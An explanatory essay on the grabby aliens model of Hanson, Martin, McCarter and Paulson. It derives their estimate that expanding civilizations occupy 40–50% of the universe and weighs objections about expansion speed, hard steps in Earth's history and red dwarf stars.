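# How much of the universe do grabby civilizations already occupy? The 40–50% estimate

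## The claim and the model behind it

The grabby aliens model describes mathematically how civilizations that expand through space would fill the universe over time. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed it with Daniel Martin of Durham University and two researchers in industry, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson. Their 2021 paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimates that these grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume. It also estimates that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

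Grabby civilizations would occupy an estimated 40–50% of space today if they exist and if the present is a fairly typical date for one to start. Nobody has observed one, and the estimate doesn't bear on whether they exist.

Most attempts to count alien civilizations use the Drake equation, which multiplies seven quantities, some of which are very uncertain. Hanson and his co-authors instead studied aliens so conspicuous that their absence from our sky is evidence.

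### What the percentage measures

The percentage refers to the whole universe, including regions so distant that none of their light has ever reached Earth. If the universe is infinite, it means the share of any sufficiently large region. The estimate is for the present cosmic time, which is the time since the Big Bang measured by a clock that moves with the general expansion of space. Cosmic time defines "now" for a galaxy billions of light-years away.

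Astronomers see distant galaxies as they were when their light set out, so a galaxy two billion light-years away appears as it was two billion years ago. Our past light cone is the set of all places and times from which light could have reached us by now, and everything we see in the night sky lies on its surface. A civilization can occupy a great deal of space today without any part of its history lying on that surface.

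Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilization that started one billion years ago, two billion light-years from Earth, and has spread at 90% of the speed of light ever since would now fill a sphere 900 million light-years in radius. Through a telescope, we would see that region as it was a billion years before the civilization began. The civilization's earliest light would reach us a billion years from now, and the edge of the sphere would arrive about 220 million years later. Space could therefore contain many such spheres that we can't yet see.

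Light from the older and nearer spheres has had time to arrive, but a selection effect explains why we don't see them. Hanson's post *Why We Can’t See Grabby Aliens* (2021) sets this out with diagrams. If a civilization spreads at nearly the speed of light and started early enough for us to see it, it has most likely reached us too, and then no one would be looking out from an untouched Earth. In *Once we can see them, it’s too late* (2021), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a tiny window for detection between the arrival of the light and the arrival of the sphere. The window is narrow only when expansion is fast. At half the speed of light, the civilization in the example would be visible from Earth for two billion years before it got here.

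### Grabby and quiet civilizations

By definition, a grabby civilization expands at a steady speed shared by all grabby civilizations, visibly changes the space it holds, lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it, and prevents others from starting inside its territory. Civilizations that do not expand in this way, including humanity today, are called quiet.

According to the Foresight Institute's *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, a summary of a talk by Hanson, a "civilization" in the model is just something that starts at one place and spreads. It need not have a central government or be coherent. The definition doesn't specify what happens when two civilizations meet, or whether they tolerate other life within their borders. It does rule out the zoo hypothesis, that aliens already surround us and hide the fact, because anyone inside a grabby volume is supposed to be able to tell.

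Grabby behavior might be very rare among civilizations. Aaronson replies that if just one in a million alien civilizations spread across a billion light-years, that would be enough for us to notice, whatever the others did. But in the model, if quiet civilizations outnumber grabby ones a million to one, then on average at most one quiet civilization in a million can have turned grabby so far.

In the model, grabby civilizations are born at random, with the same chance in every region of a given size. That chance rises with cosmic time. Each new civilization expands as a sphere at speed s, a fixed fraction of the speed of light, and stops wherever it meets another. Once a sphere covers a place, no new grabby civilization can be born there, and the place remains occupied by some grabby civilization from then on. In simulations with these rules, civilizations that start early grow large, and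 later ones fill the gaps between them.

The universe's expansion complicates the idea of a constant speed. Hanson and colleagues measure positions on a grid that stretches with space, so galaxies stay roughly in place on it, and the occupied fraction is a share of that grid. An object thrown across the grid would gradually slow relative to it, but they argue that a civilization's frontier would keep its speed because it repeatedly stops, builds from local material and launches again.

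The rules leave out a good deal, including the clustering of galaxies and the chance that expansion stalls or part of a civilization dies out. The paper calls the model "plausibly over-simplified", but defends its simplicity by arguing that every number in it can be estimated from existing data.

### Hard steps and the power law

The model uses an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983 to set how fast the chance of a birth rises with time. Carter treated the path from dead matter to a civilization as a series of steps that have to happen in order, such as the origin of life and then of complex life. Some steps are easy, but a hard step has an expected waiting time much longer than a planet stays habitable, so on most planets it never happens. Hanson compares this to picking a row of locks within a time limit, when each lock takes longer on average than the whole limit.

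Take a single hard step with expected waiting time a, on a planet that stays habitable for a much shorter time T. The chance that the step happens in time is close to T/a, so twice the time gives twice the chance. Now add another hard step, which can begin only when the first is complete. If the first happens at time u, the other has T − u left, and summing over all possible values of u gives a chance of about T²/(2a₁a₂). Every further step brings in one more factor of T. For n hard steps the chance is about

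Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

The number of steps determines how steeply the chance rises with time, and their difficulty affects only the constant. With n = 6, doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 2⁶, or 64. If each of the six steps has an expected waiting time of 100 billion years, the formula gives a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion years about a one in 46 billion chance of completing them all. For a planet that stays habitable for 10 billion years, the chance is about one in 720 million.

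On the rare planets that complete all n hard steps within the available time T, each step takes T/(n + 1) on average, however difficult it was, and the time left over at the end has the same average. Dates from Earth's past therefore provide evidence about n. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A tumor usually needs six or seven mutations, each very unlikely in any one cell during a lifetime, and the observed timing of cancers follows the power law.

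The rule also holds under some complications. A step that either succeeds at once or fails forever changes the constant but not the exponent. A fixed delay only shortens T, and adding up many planets with different constants keeps the same form.

The grabby model, however, applies the rule to a region much larger than a planet, perhaps the size of a galaxy, with time t counted from the Big Bang. The chance that a grabby civilization has appeared there by time t goes as (t/k)ⁿ, where the constant k sets the timescale. Stars in such a region form at different dates and their planets last for different periods, so the power law is only an approximation. Hanson and colleagues compared it with a more detailed formula and found that it fits at least crudely over much of the relevant range. The exponent also tends to be higher for a large region than for a single planet. They use n = 6 as their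 middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

### Three numbers from three observations

One observation sets each of the model's three unknowns, to within roughly a factor of four by the paper's own estimate. The timing of events in Earth's history gives the power n. The absence of visible alien civilizations gives the expansion speed s, since we would see slowly expanding spheres. The date of humanity's appearance, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, gives k and with it the birth rate. A single date is enough because changing k only stretches or shrinks the whole history.

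The model uses our own date even though humans are not grabby and may never become so. Hanson and colleagues justify this with an analogy. Someone on a strange planet might sense, from the way things bounce and move, that they could jump about 1.3 meters, compared with half a meter on Earth. They could conclude that the gravity is roughly that of Mars without actually jumping. Similarly, Hanson and colleagues argue that our date is usable if a grabby civilization could start from here soon. They assume that the chance of this is above zero and that, if it happens, it will happen within about ten million years, which is negligible compared with 13.8 billion.

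The analogy does answer the worry that the event may never take place, but it helps less with another. Someone who guesses at a jump knows how height depends on gravity, whereas our date is linked to the dates of grabby births only by the assumption that our place and time are not unusual among those where such civilizations begin. The calculations therefore give an equal chance to every origin rank, which is a civilization's percentile place in the order of grabby births from first to last. The calculations also assume that no further hard step or long delay lies between a civilization like ours and expansion. If one did, grabby births would tend to come later than our date suggests.

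The same model offers an explanation for human earliness, the claim that humans appeared much sooner than most advanced life would if nothing prevented later arrivals. Many stars will far outlast the Sun, and under the power law advanced life is much more likely to appear on long-lived planets, so most civilizations ought to arise in the far future. But if grabby civilizations will soon hold all of space, any civilization that starts in an empty region has to do so before then, and humans are not early relative to that deadline.

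### Olson's models and the wording of the estimate

Much of this structure comes from S. Jay Olson, a physicist at Boise State University, whom Hanson and colleagues credit. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), Olson treated expanding civilizations like bubbles in a phase transition, such as steam forming in boiling water. They appear at random points, and each grows until it meets others. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), Olson assumes that they all expand at the same speed because they would run into similar practical limits of technology.

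An early form of the deadline appears in Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2018), which assumed that humanity's arrival time is typical of civilizations at our stage and noted that the filling of the universe cuts off late arrivals. Olson worked through 81 scenarios, with humans arriving at the average date or somewhat late. His basic birth rate followed the formation of Earth-like planets, with a window of 4.5 to 6 billion years for advanced life to evolve on each, so lasting a trillion years gave a planet no extra chance of producing it. Hanson and colleagues replaced this with the power law, which is cruder but includes the hard steps that their case for humans being early depends on.

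Hanson introduced the model on his blog in late 2020, in *How Far To Grabby Aliens?*. According to the Grabby Aliens press release (2021), the four authors were strangers who came together that December in response to a tweet. The wording of the estimate then changed several times. On 8 January 2021, Hanson wrote on his blog that grabby civilizations already control about 40% of the universe, on average, when a new one starts. The first draft of the paper, in February, gave "over a third" for the same average. Within days, the abstract of Hanson's talk *A simple model of grabby aliens* (2021) put the share "now" at about 40%. By late March, the draft gave the average as "a third to a half". The September 2021 version and the text in *The Astrophysical Journal* give 40–50% as the share today.

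These wordings describe two quantities, the average share of the universe occupied at the moments when grabby civilizations start and the share occupied now. The two are equal only if the present is a typical such moment. The published article gives both, a third to a half for the average and 40–50% for now. Later summaries round upward. Durham University says grabby aliens occupy about half of space, and an October 2022 post by Hanson, reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, gives "roughly half of the universe". The press release begins "Aliens are real", but an estimate of how much space grabby civilizations would hold cannot support that statement, because it assumes they exist. The support would have to come from how early humans appeared in the universe's history.

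## How the model produces 40–50%, and what the empty sky does to it

Hanson and colleagues got their percentage from a computer simulation. The program scatters 100 million candidate civilizations at random through a box of space, with birth dates that follow the power law. It then checks them from earliest to latest, and keeps a candidate only if no civilization it has already kept, expanding at the common speed, could have reached the candidate's position by its birth date. Opposite faces of the box are joined, so a civilization that expands past one side comes back in at the other, and the simulated space has no edges.

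The survivors are the model's grabby civilizations. When each one originates, the program measures the fraction of the box that others already occupy. This fraction is close to zero for the first civilizations and close to 100% for the last. Nobody knows what rank humanity would have in this order, so the 40–50% estimate is an average over all ranks with equal weight.

With n = 6, the middle half of the ranks fall at times when 17% to 68% of space is occupied. With n = 12, the range is 19% to 71%. So 40–50% is a range for the average share occupied, and the model allows a much wider range for the actual share today.

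### Deriving the average

The average can also be calculated from the paper's assumptions without the simulation. The calculation is easiest in the coordinates that Hanson and colleagues use, co-moving distance and conformal time. Co-moving distance is measured on a grid that stretches with space. In conformal time, each year counts for less the more the universe has stretched. A frontier with a constant local speed then covers equal co-moving distances in equal conformal times, as it would if space did not expand.

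The paper approximates the stretching by assuming that distances grow as t^(2/3), where t is ordinary time since the Big Bang. Conformal time τ then grows as t^(1/3), so a chance of birth that rises as tⁿ in ordinary time rises as τ³ⁿ in conformal time.

A point in space at conformal time τ is empty if no candidate was born early enough and near enough to have reached it. A candidate born at an earlier time τ′ could have reached the point from anywhere within a distance s(τ − τ′), and the volume of that sphere grows as (τ − τ′)³. Adding up the candidates that could have reached the point, over all earlier times, gives an expected number u that grows as τ³ⁿ⁺³. Since the candidates are independent, the chance that there are none is e^(−u), so the occupied fraction is 1 − e^(−u).

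In ordinary time, u grows as tⁿ⁺¹, which is t⁷ when n = 6, so space fills quickly once it starts to fill. If grabby civilizations occupied 10% of space 10 billion years after the Big Bang, they would occupy 90% by about 15.5 billion years.

The remaining step is to average over births. Candidates appear at a rate proportional to τ³ⁿ⁻¹, and a fraction e^(−u) of them fall in empty space and survive. Expressed in terms of u, the density of surviving births is proportional to u^(k−1) e^(−u), with k = n/(n + 1). Statisticians call this a gamma distribution with shape k. The average of e^(−u) over it is 2^(−k), so the mean occupied fraction is

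1 − 2^(−k), where k = n/(n + 1).

This comes to 29% for n = 1, 41% for n = 3, 45% for n = 6 and 47% for n = 12, and can't exceed 50%. In the same distribution, the middle half of ranks runs from 19% to 69% occupied when n = 6, close to the simulation's 17% and 68%.

The average approaches its limit of 50% when n is large because births are then spread evenly over the filling of space. As many happen while the occupied fraction goes from 10% to 20% as while it goes from 80% to 90%, so the average occupied fraction at birth is one half. When n is smaller, more births happen early, when less space is occupied, and the average is lower.

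The expansion speed, the birth rate and the date of 13.8 billion years affect when space fills and how large each civilization gets, but not how full space is at a typical birth. The way the paper approximates cosmic expansion matters only a little. In the paper's fits, t^0.9 matches the first 20 billion years better than t^(2/3), and using it raises the average for n = 6 from 45% to 48%.

The share of space already occupied depends almost entirely on humanity's rank in the order in which grabby civilizations are born. If humanity stood a tenth of the way through that order, about 6% of space would be occupied now. If it stood nine-tenths of the way through, about 87% would be. The 40–50% estimate comes from giving every possible rank equal weight.

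A model without this assumption can produce almost any percentage. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses the same kind of exponential formula but allows any birth rate, as long as it is constant over time. It assumes that civilizations could start appearing 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Civilizations expanding at a tenth of the speed of light would then fill half the universe by today if about one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. By the same formula, ten times as many births would bring the occupied share to 99.9%.

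### Why blocked births do no harm

The calculation counts every candidate, including those that an earlier civilization prevented from starting. Hanson questioned this in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, a reply to Tristan Cook's replication of the model. He worried that the formula Cook had taken from Olson treats alien volumes as independent when they are not, but he doubted that the error was large.

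Counting civilizations that were blocked from starting causes no error in the occupied fraction, provided everyone expands at the same speed. Suppose civilization A reaches a place before B would have started there. If B had started anyway, its sphere would have stayed inside A's forever, because A's frontier had already passed B's starting point and moves just as fast. Counting B therefore adds no occupied space. Olson borrowed this argument from the physics of phase transitions, where imagining "virtual bubbles" inside real ones doesn't change the total volume. The formula requires only that the candidate civilizations be independent, even though the surviving ones are not.

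The argument fails when civilizations expand at different speeds, because a fast civilization born inside a slow one's sphere would break out of it. Olson uses different equations for that case. The formula also doesn't give the spread in size among individual civilizations, which depends on where their neighbors are. Hanson's worry applies more strongly to that spread.

### The empty sky

The average so far includes civilizations that would see others in the sky when they begin. We see none, which is evidence about both the expansion speed and our rank.

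The same calculation quantifies the selection effect in Hanson's diagrams, by which most fast expanders that we could see would already be here. Light travels c/s times as fast as the frontier, so the number of candidate births whose light could have reached a point is q = (c/s)³ times u. If the frontier moves at half the speed of light, q is 8, and at three-quarters it is about 2.4. The chance that no light has arrived is e^(−qu). Counting blocked births again doesn't change this result, since whoever blocked them would be visible too. Averaged over births, a share (s/c)^(3k) of new civilizations have an empty sky.

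Having an empty sky also changes the expected occupied fraction. Civilizations with nothing in view tend to be early ones, born when less space was occupied. Among them the mean occupied fraction is

1 − (q/(q + 1))^k.

With n = 6, the two formulas give these values:

| Expansion speed | New civilizations with an empty sky | Mean occupied fraction, all births | Mean occupied fraction, given an empty sky |
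|---|---|---|---|
| c | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.9c | 76% | 45% | 37% |
| 0.75c | 48% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.5c | 17% | 45% | 10% |
| 0.33c | 6% | 45% | 3% |

The speed estimate is based on the second column. Hanson and colleagues report that an empty sky becomes more likely than not once civilizations expand at above about 75% of the speed of light, and the formula puts the threshold at 0.76c. They regard speeds below a third of the speed of light as very unlikely and conclude that grabby civilizations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light. If we start by treating every speed up to c as equally likely, the formula gives a 92% chance that s is above 0.5c.

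The paper's method overstates the case for the highest speeds. Hanson and colleagues divide the number of new civilizations with an empty sky by the number without one, and tell readers to multiply their prior by the result. That ratio grows without limit as the expansion speed s approaches c. The correct multiplier is the share of new civilizations with an empty sky, which never exceeds one. Hanson's earlier post *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens* understates the case for high speeds, because it puts the chance of seeing nothing at roughly s/c. That is about right for a universe with one dimension of space, like the one in the post's diagrams, but in three dimensions the chance falls much faster as expansion slows.

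The speed estimate also requires that a visible civilization would be hard to miss, and in the model's geometry it would be. In the simulation with n = 6 and s = 0.5c, the angular size of the largest territory visible at a civilization's birth has quartiles of 0.13 and 0.91 radians, or about 8 and 52 degrees. For comparison, the Moon is half a degree across. According to the post, small territories are rare because a territory looks small only when its light has just begun to arrive, which is a short part of the period in which it could be visible.

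The last column of the table shows a problem with the 40–50% estimate. Hanson and colleagues note that seeing no aliens should shift us toward an earlier rank, and they add, correctly, that this doesn't weaken the case for high speed. But their estimate averages over all births, including those with other civilizations in view. Given that we see none, it holds as an estimate of the share occupied now only if expansion is very close to the speed of light. At three-quarters of that speed the share is about 26%, and at half, the paper's lower bound, it is about 10%. Averaging over speeds, again with every speed equally likely beforehand, gives about 29%.

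If civilizations visibly change their territory only long after reaching it, an empty sky is weaker evidence of an early rank, and the occupied fraction would not have to fall as far. The model assumes that territory looks different as soon as a civilization arrives, but Olson allowed for a delay between the first probes and any visible change. Space stretches during the delay, so the visible boundary can spread faster than light even though no probe does. In one of Olson's scenarios, probes travel at 94% of the speed of light and visible changes follow 800 million years later. Civilizations then hold 98.8% of the universe today but are visible from only 2.5% of the remaining space. In another, with probes at half the speed of light and a delay of 100 million years, they hold 88% and have been visible from almost everywhere since about 12.5 billion years after the Big Bang.

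### Can anything expand that fast?

David Kipping objects to the high speed in a video, calling near-light speed a "Get Out of Jail Free card" because no experiment could show it to be false. Hanson replies in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that nobody can directly test any claim about alien speeds until we see aliens, and that a fast speed would then be as easy to confirm as a slow one. He adds that we will learn much sooner how fast our own craft can go, first from engineering studies and later from actual flights.

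The reply is right that the speed is open to evidence. If engineers established that nothing could cross intergalactic space faster than a tenth of the speed of light, that would be strong evidence against the model, since only about 0.3% of new civilizations would then have an empty sky. Kipping's complaint is stronger when it is only about the sky. A universe with no grabby civilizations looks exactly like one in which they expand at nearly the speed of light, so we can't distinguish the two by seeing nothing.

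The astrophysicist Avi Loeb objects that such speeds would require unrealistic energy and shielding. Hanson answers that these civilizations could be millions to billions of years ahead of us, that promising designs already exist for 0.15c, and that he infers the high speed from data rather than assuming it.

The last point is correct, but it doesn't show that the speed is achievable. Grabby civilizations must expand that fast if they exist and we see none, so anyone who thinks Loeb is right about the engineering should doubt that they exist. The designs for 0.15c don't help much, because at that speed fewer than 1% of new civilizations would have an empty sky. Olson's models allow for similar speeds, and Olson lists sustained relativistic travel as an assumption about future technology. The suggested craft would run on microscopic black holes and collect fuel between galaxies.

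### Expansion that doesn't show

The speed estimate would also fail if we had overlooked evidence of grabby civilizations. Hanson and colleagues consider the possibility that these civilizations change the look of their territory only slightly, and that astronomers haven't yet noticed the difference. The model would still apply as long as we could tell if we were inside such a territory, but we could no longer infer a minimum expansion speed from the empty sky.

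In that case, astronomers could search for the borders. A sphere seen from outside has a circular edge, so the sky should contain long circular arcs where slightly altered regions meet unaltered ones. If civilizations expanded more slowly, there would be more arcs, because more territories would be in view.

The 40–50% estimate would also hold if grabby civilizations' territories were hard to detect. We couldn't yet tell whether the sky is empty, so we would have no reason to favor an early rank. The average for n = 6 would then return to 45%, whatever the speed.

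*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) raises a more far-reaching doubt about whether expansion would be conspicuous at all. Ivliev, an independent researcher, expects an advanced civilization to spread through small automated probes that carry archives and biological material as a backup against disaster. The probes would lie dormant for long periods, limit their own replication and leave living worlds alone, to reduce risk, waste heat and the chance of detection. Seeing no frontier in the sky would then be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Ivliev notes that an infrared survey for galaxies dominated by waste heat found no obvious cases, but this is evidence only against civilizations that use energy on that scale.

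The argument shows that expansion could be quiet, but not that all of it would be. Ivliev argues that not every civilization would stay at home, because independent civilizations would have different values and a small minority would be enough to seed a large region. The same reasoning suggests that not all expansion would be quiet. A minority that used its territory intensively would be visible, and the grabby model describes that minority.

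The 40–50% calculation applies to quiet expansion only if that expansion prevents new civilizations from starting. The formula 1 − 2^(−k) needs only births, equal speeds and blocking, so it doesn't depend on visibility. Kipping therefore drops the visibility assumption and keeps only the requirement that occupied regions stop producing observers like us. Ivliev's probes would not meet that requirement because they would leave living worlds alone. New civilizations could then keep appearing in occupied territory, so our own appearance would no longer show that our region is empty.

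## Evidence from Earth's history and from small stars

The number of hard steps and the lifetimes of planets have little effect on the 40–50% estimate, but they determine whether humans are early at all. If we arrived at an ordinary time, there is no early arrival for grabby civilizations to explain, and the model loses its main support.

### Counting the hard steps

Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the lengths of two gaps in Earth's history. If life on Earth passed e hard steps within a habitable window of about 5.4 billion years, each gap, including the time left over at the end, should average 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which gives e = 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which gives e = 12.5. The gap before life appeared could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 billion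 years, which gives values of e from 26 down to 5.7. Hanson and colleagues conclude that a middle estimate should be at least 6.

A single gap is weak evidence, because random gaps vary in length by almost as much as their average. With six hard steps, the first gap would be 0.4 billion years or shorter 37% of the time, and the last would be 1.1 billion years or longer 25% of the time. With three steps, the chances are 21% and 50%, so three steps fit the data about as well as six. With twelve, the last gap would be that long only about 7% of the time.

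The exponent n in the grabby model can differ from e. Easy steps and fixed delays lower n by using up part of the window. Hard steps that happened before life reached Earth, or that still lie ahead of us, would raise it. Moving from single planets to galaxy-sized regions also raises it, and the simplified formula for cosmic expansion understates the effective exponent by roughly a factor of three. Given these adjustments, Hanson and colleagues call their middle value of 6, in a range of 3 to 12, conservative.

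The estimated number of hard steps also depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. Carter at first proposed only one or two, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024). He assumed that life could last as long as the Sun, which has 5 billion of its 10 billion years remaining, and the formula then gives one step. Later models reduced the estimate of the remaining time to between 1.0 and 1.9 billion years, and Carter raised the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). With 1.8 billion years left, the last gap would give e = 2.4, a little below the range that Hanson and colleagues use.

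### How early are we?

To find out how early humans are, Hanson and colleagues calculate when advanced life would appear if no civilization ever stopped another from starting. The rate at cosmic time t is proportional to

∫ ρ(b) × (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ × [H(L) − H(t − b)] db.

Here b is the date when a star forms, and the integral adds up all stars whose planets could still be habitable at time t. The first factor, ρ(b), is the rate at which suitable stars form. The second factor comes from the power law, since a planet of age t − b completes its last hard step at a rate proportional to its age to the power n − 1. The bracket gives the share of planets still habitable at that age, where H describes the distribution of planet lifetimes and L is the longest lifetime allowed.

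"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" assumes that the formation of suitable stars peaks 12 billion years after the Big Bang, well after the peak for stars in general, because nearby explosions sterilized many early planets. Its estimate of planet lifetimes starts from the lifetimes of stars. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and some last 2,000 times as long. With n = 6, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is 5⁶, or 15,625, times as likely to produce advanced life as one that stays habitable for 10 billion.

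If planets can last more than a trillion years, and small stars suit life as well as large ones do, less than 1% of advanced life would have appeared by today, whatever the other settings. This holds even if large stars suit life much better, as long as n is above 1.5. Even with tight limits on planet lifetimes, humans are fairly early, in roughly the first 10% of advanced life with n = 6 and a limit of 10 billion years, n = 3 and 15 billion, or n = 2 and 20 billion. Moving the peak of star formation earlier makes only a modest difference.

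The paper's abstract goes further, placing more than 99% of advanced life after today unless both n is below 3 and no planet lasts beyond 50 billion years. That can't be right as worded, because the body of the paper gives a rank of up to 10.6% for n = 6 and a limit of 10 billion years. A short limit on planet lifetimes weakens the puzzle a good deal even when n is high.

The same calculation gives some evidence against a high n. If planets can last more than about 20 billion years and n is above about 4, fewer than 10% of the civilizations that had appeared by now would have a star as young as the Sun. A deadline can't explain the Sun's youth, since the comparison covers only civilizations that appeared before the deadline. Hanson and colleagues suggest that either the exponent for planets is lower or life passed some of its hard steps near an older star before it reached Earth, which is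 a form of panspermia.

### From planets to galaxies

Hanson and colleagues checked the grabby model's power law against this more detailed integral. They fitted a power law to the integral at the dates when grabby civilizations would start. If humanity has a middle rank among those dates, the fit is on average within a factor of two when either n is at least 10, or n is at least 3 and planets can last more than 50 billion years.

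The power law fits worse if humanity is among the first. Most grabby civilizations would then be born after the peak in star formation, when the supply of new planets is falling but the power law keeps rising. The power law would still fit only if n is very large, or if n is substantial and planets are long-lived. This is a problem for the model because the empty sky suggests that humanity ranks early, unless grabby civilizations expand at very close to the speed of light. The model's least reliable predictions are late births, long waits before we meet anyone and very large territories.

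Short planet lifetimes also make the fit poor, so this evidence affects the percentage slightly more than the formula suggests. If births followed the supply of new planets and the rate stayed constant, the average would be 29%, the formula's value for n = 1.

### Were there any hard steps?

In a 2024 video that Hanson quotes in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Kipping objects that we don't know whether the hard-steps model is true. He suggests that intelligence may be inevitable after a few billion years, as life adapts to an environment that changes on the timescale of the Sun's life. Hanson replies that our arrival about halfway through the Sun's life would then be a coincidence, whereas hard steps explain it. On planets where life completes a series of unlikely steps, it usually finishes late in the time available.

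Kipping also objects that the model assumes the same number of hard steps on every planet. Hanson answers that the difficulty of steps varies enormously, so one route to intelligence is probably much easier than the rest. Most intelligent life would then arise by that route and share its number of hard steps.

Mills and colleagues, a team of Earth scientists and astrophysicists, made a much more detailed case against hard steps in *Science Advances* in 2025. They examined the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. These steps are usually thought improbable because each seems to have happened only once.

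They offer two other explanations. An event may have happened several times and left only one surviving line. *Paulinella*, a genus of amoeba, acquired photosynthetic structures around 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants, and only three species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, paleontologists would almost certainly have missed this second origin. Alternatively, the first success may have prevented later ones. Early life may have outcompeted any newcomers, and the oxygen it eventually released destroyed the conditions in which life began.

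Mills and colleagues argue that humans took so long to appear because Earth wasn't ready. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history so far. Complex cells and animals could not evolve before the first lasting rise in oxygen, between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. On this view, each step happened without much difficulty once conditions allowed it.

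If they are right, n for a planet like Earth would be close to zero, and we could not infer the number of steps from the time remaining. Humans would also no longer look especially early. On the star-formation curves that Hanson and colleagues use, about a fifth of suitable stars formed before the Sun. If every planet took as long as Earth did to produce a civilization, we would rank near the 20th percentile, which needs no special explanation.

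Hanson's point about timing still has some force. Mills and colleagues tie the rise of oxygen to photosynthesis and geology, and neither has an obvious link to the Sun's lifetime. Their model explains why humans couldn't have come much earlier, but not why the conditions for us arrived so near the end of Earth's habitable period. But this is a single coincidence between two durations, so it can't settle the matter. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted hard steps, and they accept that the rise of oxygen might itself have been an improbable step.

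They also concede that the five candidates are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart, as the hard-steps model seems to predict. This isn't strong support for the model, because it predicts equal gaps only on average. In any one history, the gaps should vary nearly as much as their average length, and the actual gaps vary less than half that much. Researchers still use the model. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) notes the alternative from Mills and colleagues but works with hard steps.

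Observing the atmospheres of Earth-like planets would be a better test. Oxygen should be common on the older planets if the steps are easy, but rare even on planets with life if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is hard.

### How quickly did life begin?

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, argues that the origin of life was not a hard step. If Earth's biosphere lasts for a time T, and life left its first trace after a time x, the odds favor a quick start over a slow one by at least T/(2x). Fossils 3.7 billion years old give odds of about 4 to 1. A recent study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, which cuts x to 0.2 billion years and raises the odds to 13 to 1. Kipping cautions that this date may be wrong, and that planets like Earth may be rare.

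The 2 in that formula comes from treating everything between the first life and intelligence as one hard step. With m hard steps after the origin of life, the 2 becomes m + 1. Five later steps reduce the odds from 13:1 to about 4:1, because when six hard steps all fit into a planet's history, the first usually happens early.

A short first gap can therefore mean that life starts easily or that many hard steps followed it. Hanson and colleagues assume the latter when they derive e = 12.5. If Kipping is right, that estimate no longer holds, but the time remaining for complex life still implies about four hard steps, so the earliness puzzle remains. The length of the first gap also depends on which evidence is used. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) gives 3.465 billion years as the age of the oldest undisputed fossils. Using that date instead of 4.2 billion years lowers e from about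 25 to about 5.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, find that life's early start doesn't rule out its being rare. Suppose life began on a planet 0.5 billion years into a 10-billion-year window. In their formula, the best-fitting rate for the origin of life makes that timing only about seven times as likely as an extremely slow rate does. This is weak evidence, because the rate could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude. Our existence firmly excludes only rates so low that observers would probably not arise anywhere.

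### Red dwarfs

Kipping also objects in the video that our apparent earliness has a simpler explanation. Red dwarfs, the smallest stars, make up about three-quarters of all stars, and the longest-lived shine for trillions of years. If their planets never produce advanced life, the calculation should exclude most of the distant future that makes us look early.

In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) turns this into a statistical argument. We live in the first 0.1% of the period in which stars will shine, and we orbit a yellow star when most stars are red. Kipping simulated a million stars and varied two limits: the smallest star that can host observers and the longest time a planet can keep producing them. The hypothesis that we are merely lucky did worse by a factor of about 1,600. If planets can produce observers for at most 10 billion years, stars below 0.34 solar masses are excluded as hosts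 at about 95% confidence.

The factor of 1,600 is evidence against luck but not against grabby civilizations, because Kipping's comparison did not include a deadline. A deadline would explain our early date but not our yellow star, since most stars today are already red dwarfs. Hanson concedes that our having a yellow star is modestly surprising, though he notes that small stars account for a smaller share of the universe's potential planetary life than of its stars. Hard steps add to the surprise. According to *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019), they make a yellow star an unlikely home unless life is impossible on planets that always keep one face toward their star, as many red dwarf planets do.

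Excluding small stars doesn't explain why humans appeared so early if there were several hard steps. By the stellar lifetimes Kipping uses, a star of 0.34 solar masses lasts about 330 billion years, and one of 0.6 solar masses lasts about 45 billion. With six hard steps (n = 6), humans are still very early under either lifetime. The 10-billion-year limit on how long planets stay suitable for life reduces the puzzle more. Kipping takes this limit from geological estimates that planets stop being suitable long before small stars burn out.

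Hanson and colleagues reply that the usual objections to red dwarf planets, such as stellar flares and loss of atmosphere, rest on the assumption that advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. They argue that ocean worlds, which are common, avoid most of these problems. No one knows whether such worlds can produce a technological civilization. If Mills and colleagues are right that fire-based industry needs an oxygen-rich atmosphere, a civilization on an ocean world would have to develop quite differently.

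Brewer and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion than Kipping from the fact that we orbit a yellow star. It is evidence against red dwarfs hosting a large majority of all observers, but the two kinds of star could still host comparable numbers. Yellow stars might also produce more individuals per civilization. Unless we assume that life follows a similar timetable around both kinds of star, we can't infer from when we appeared when life appears around red dwarfs, and most of that life could lie far in the future.

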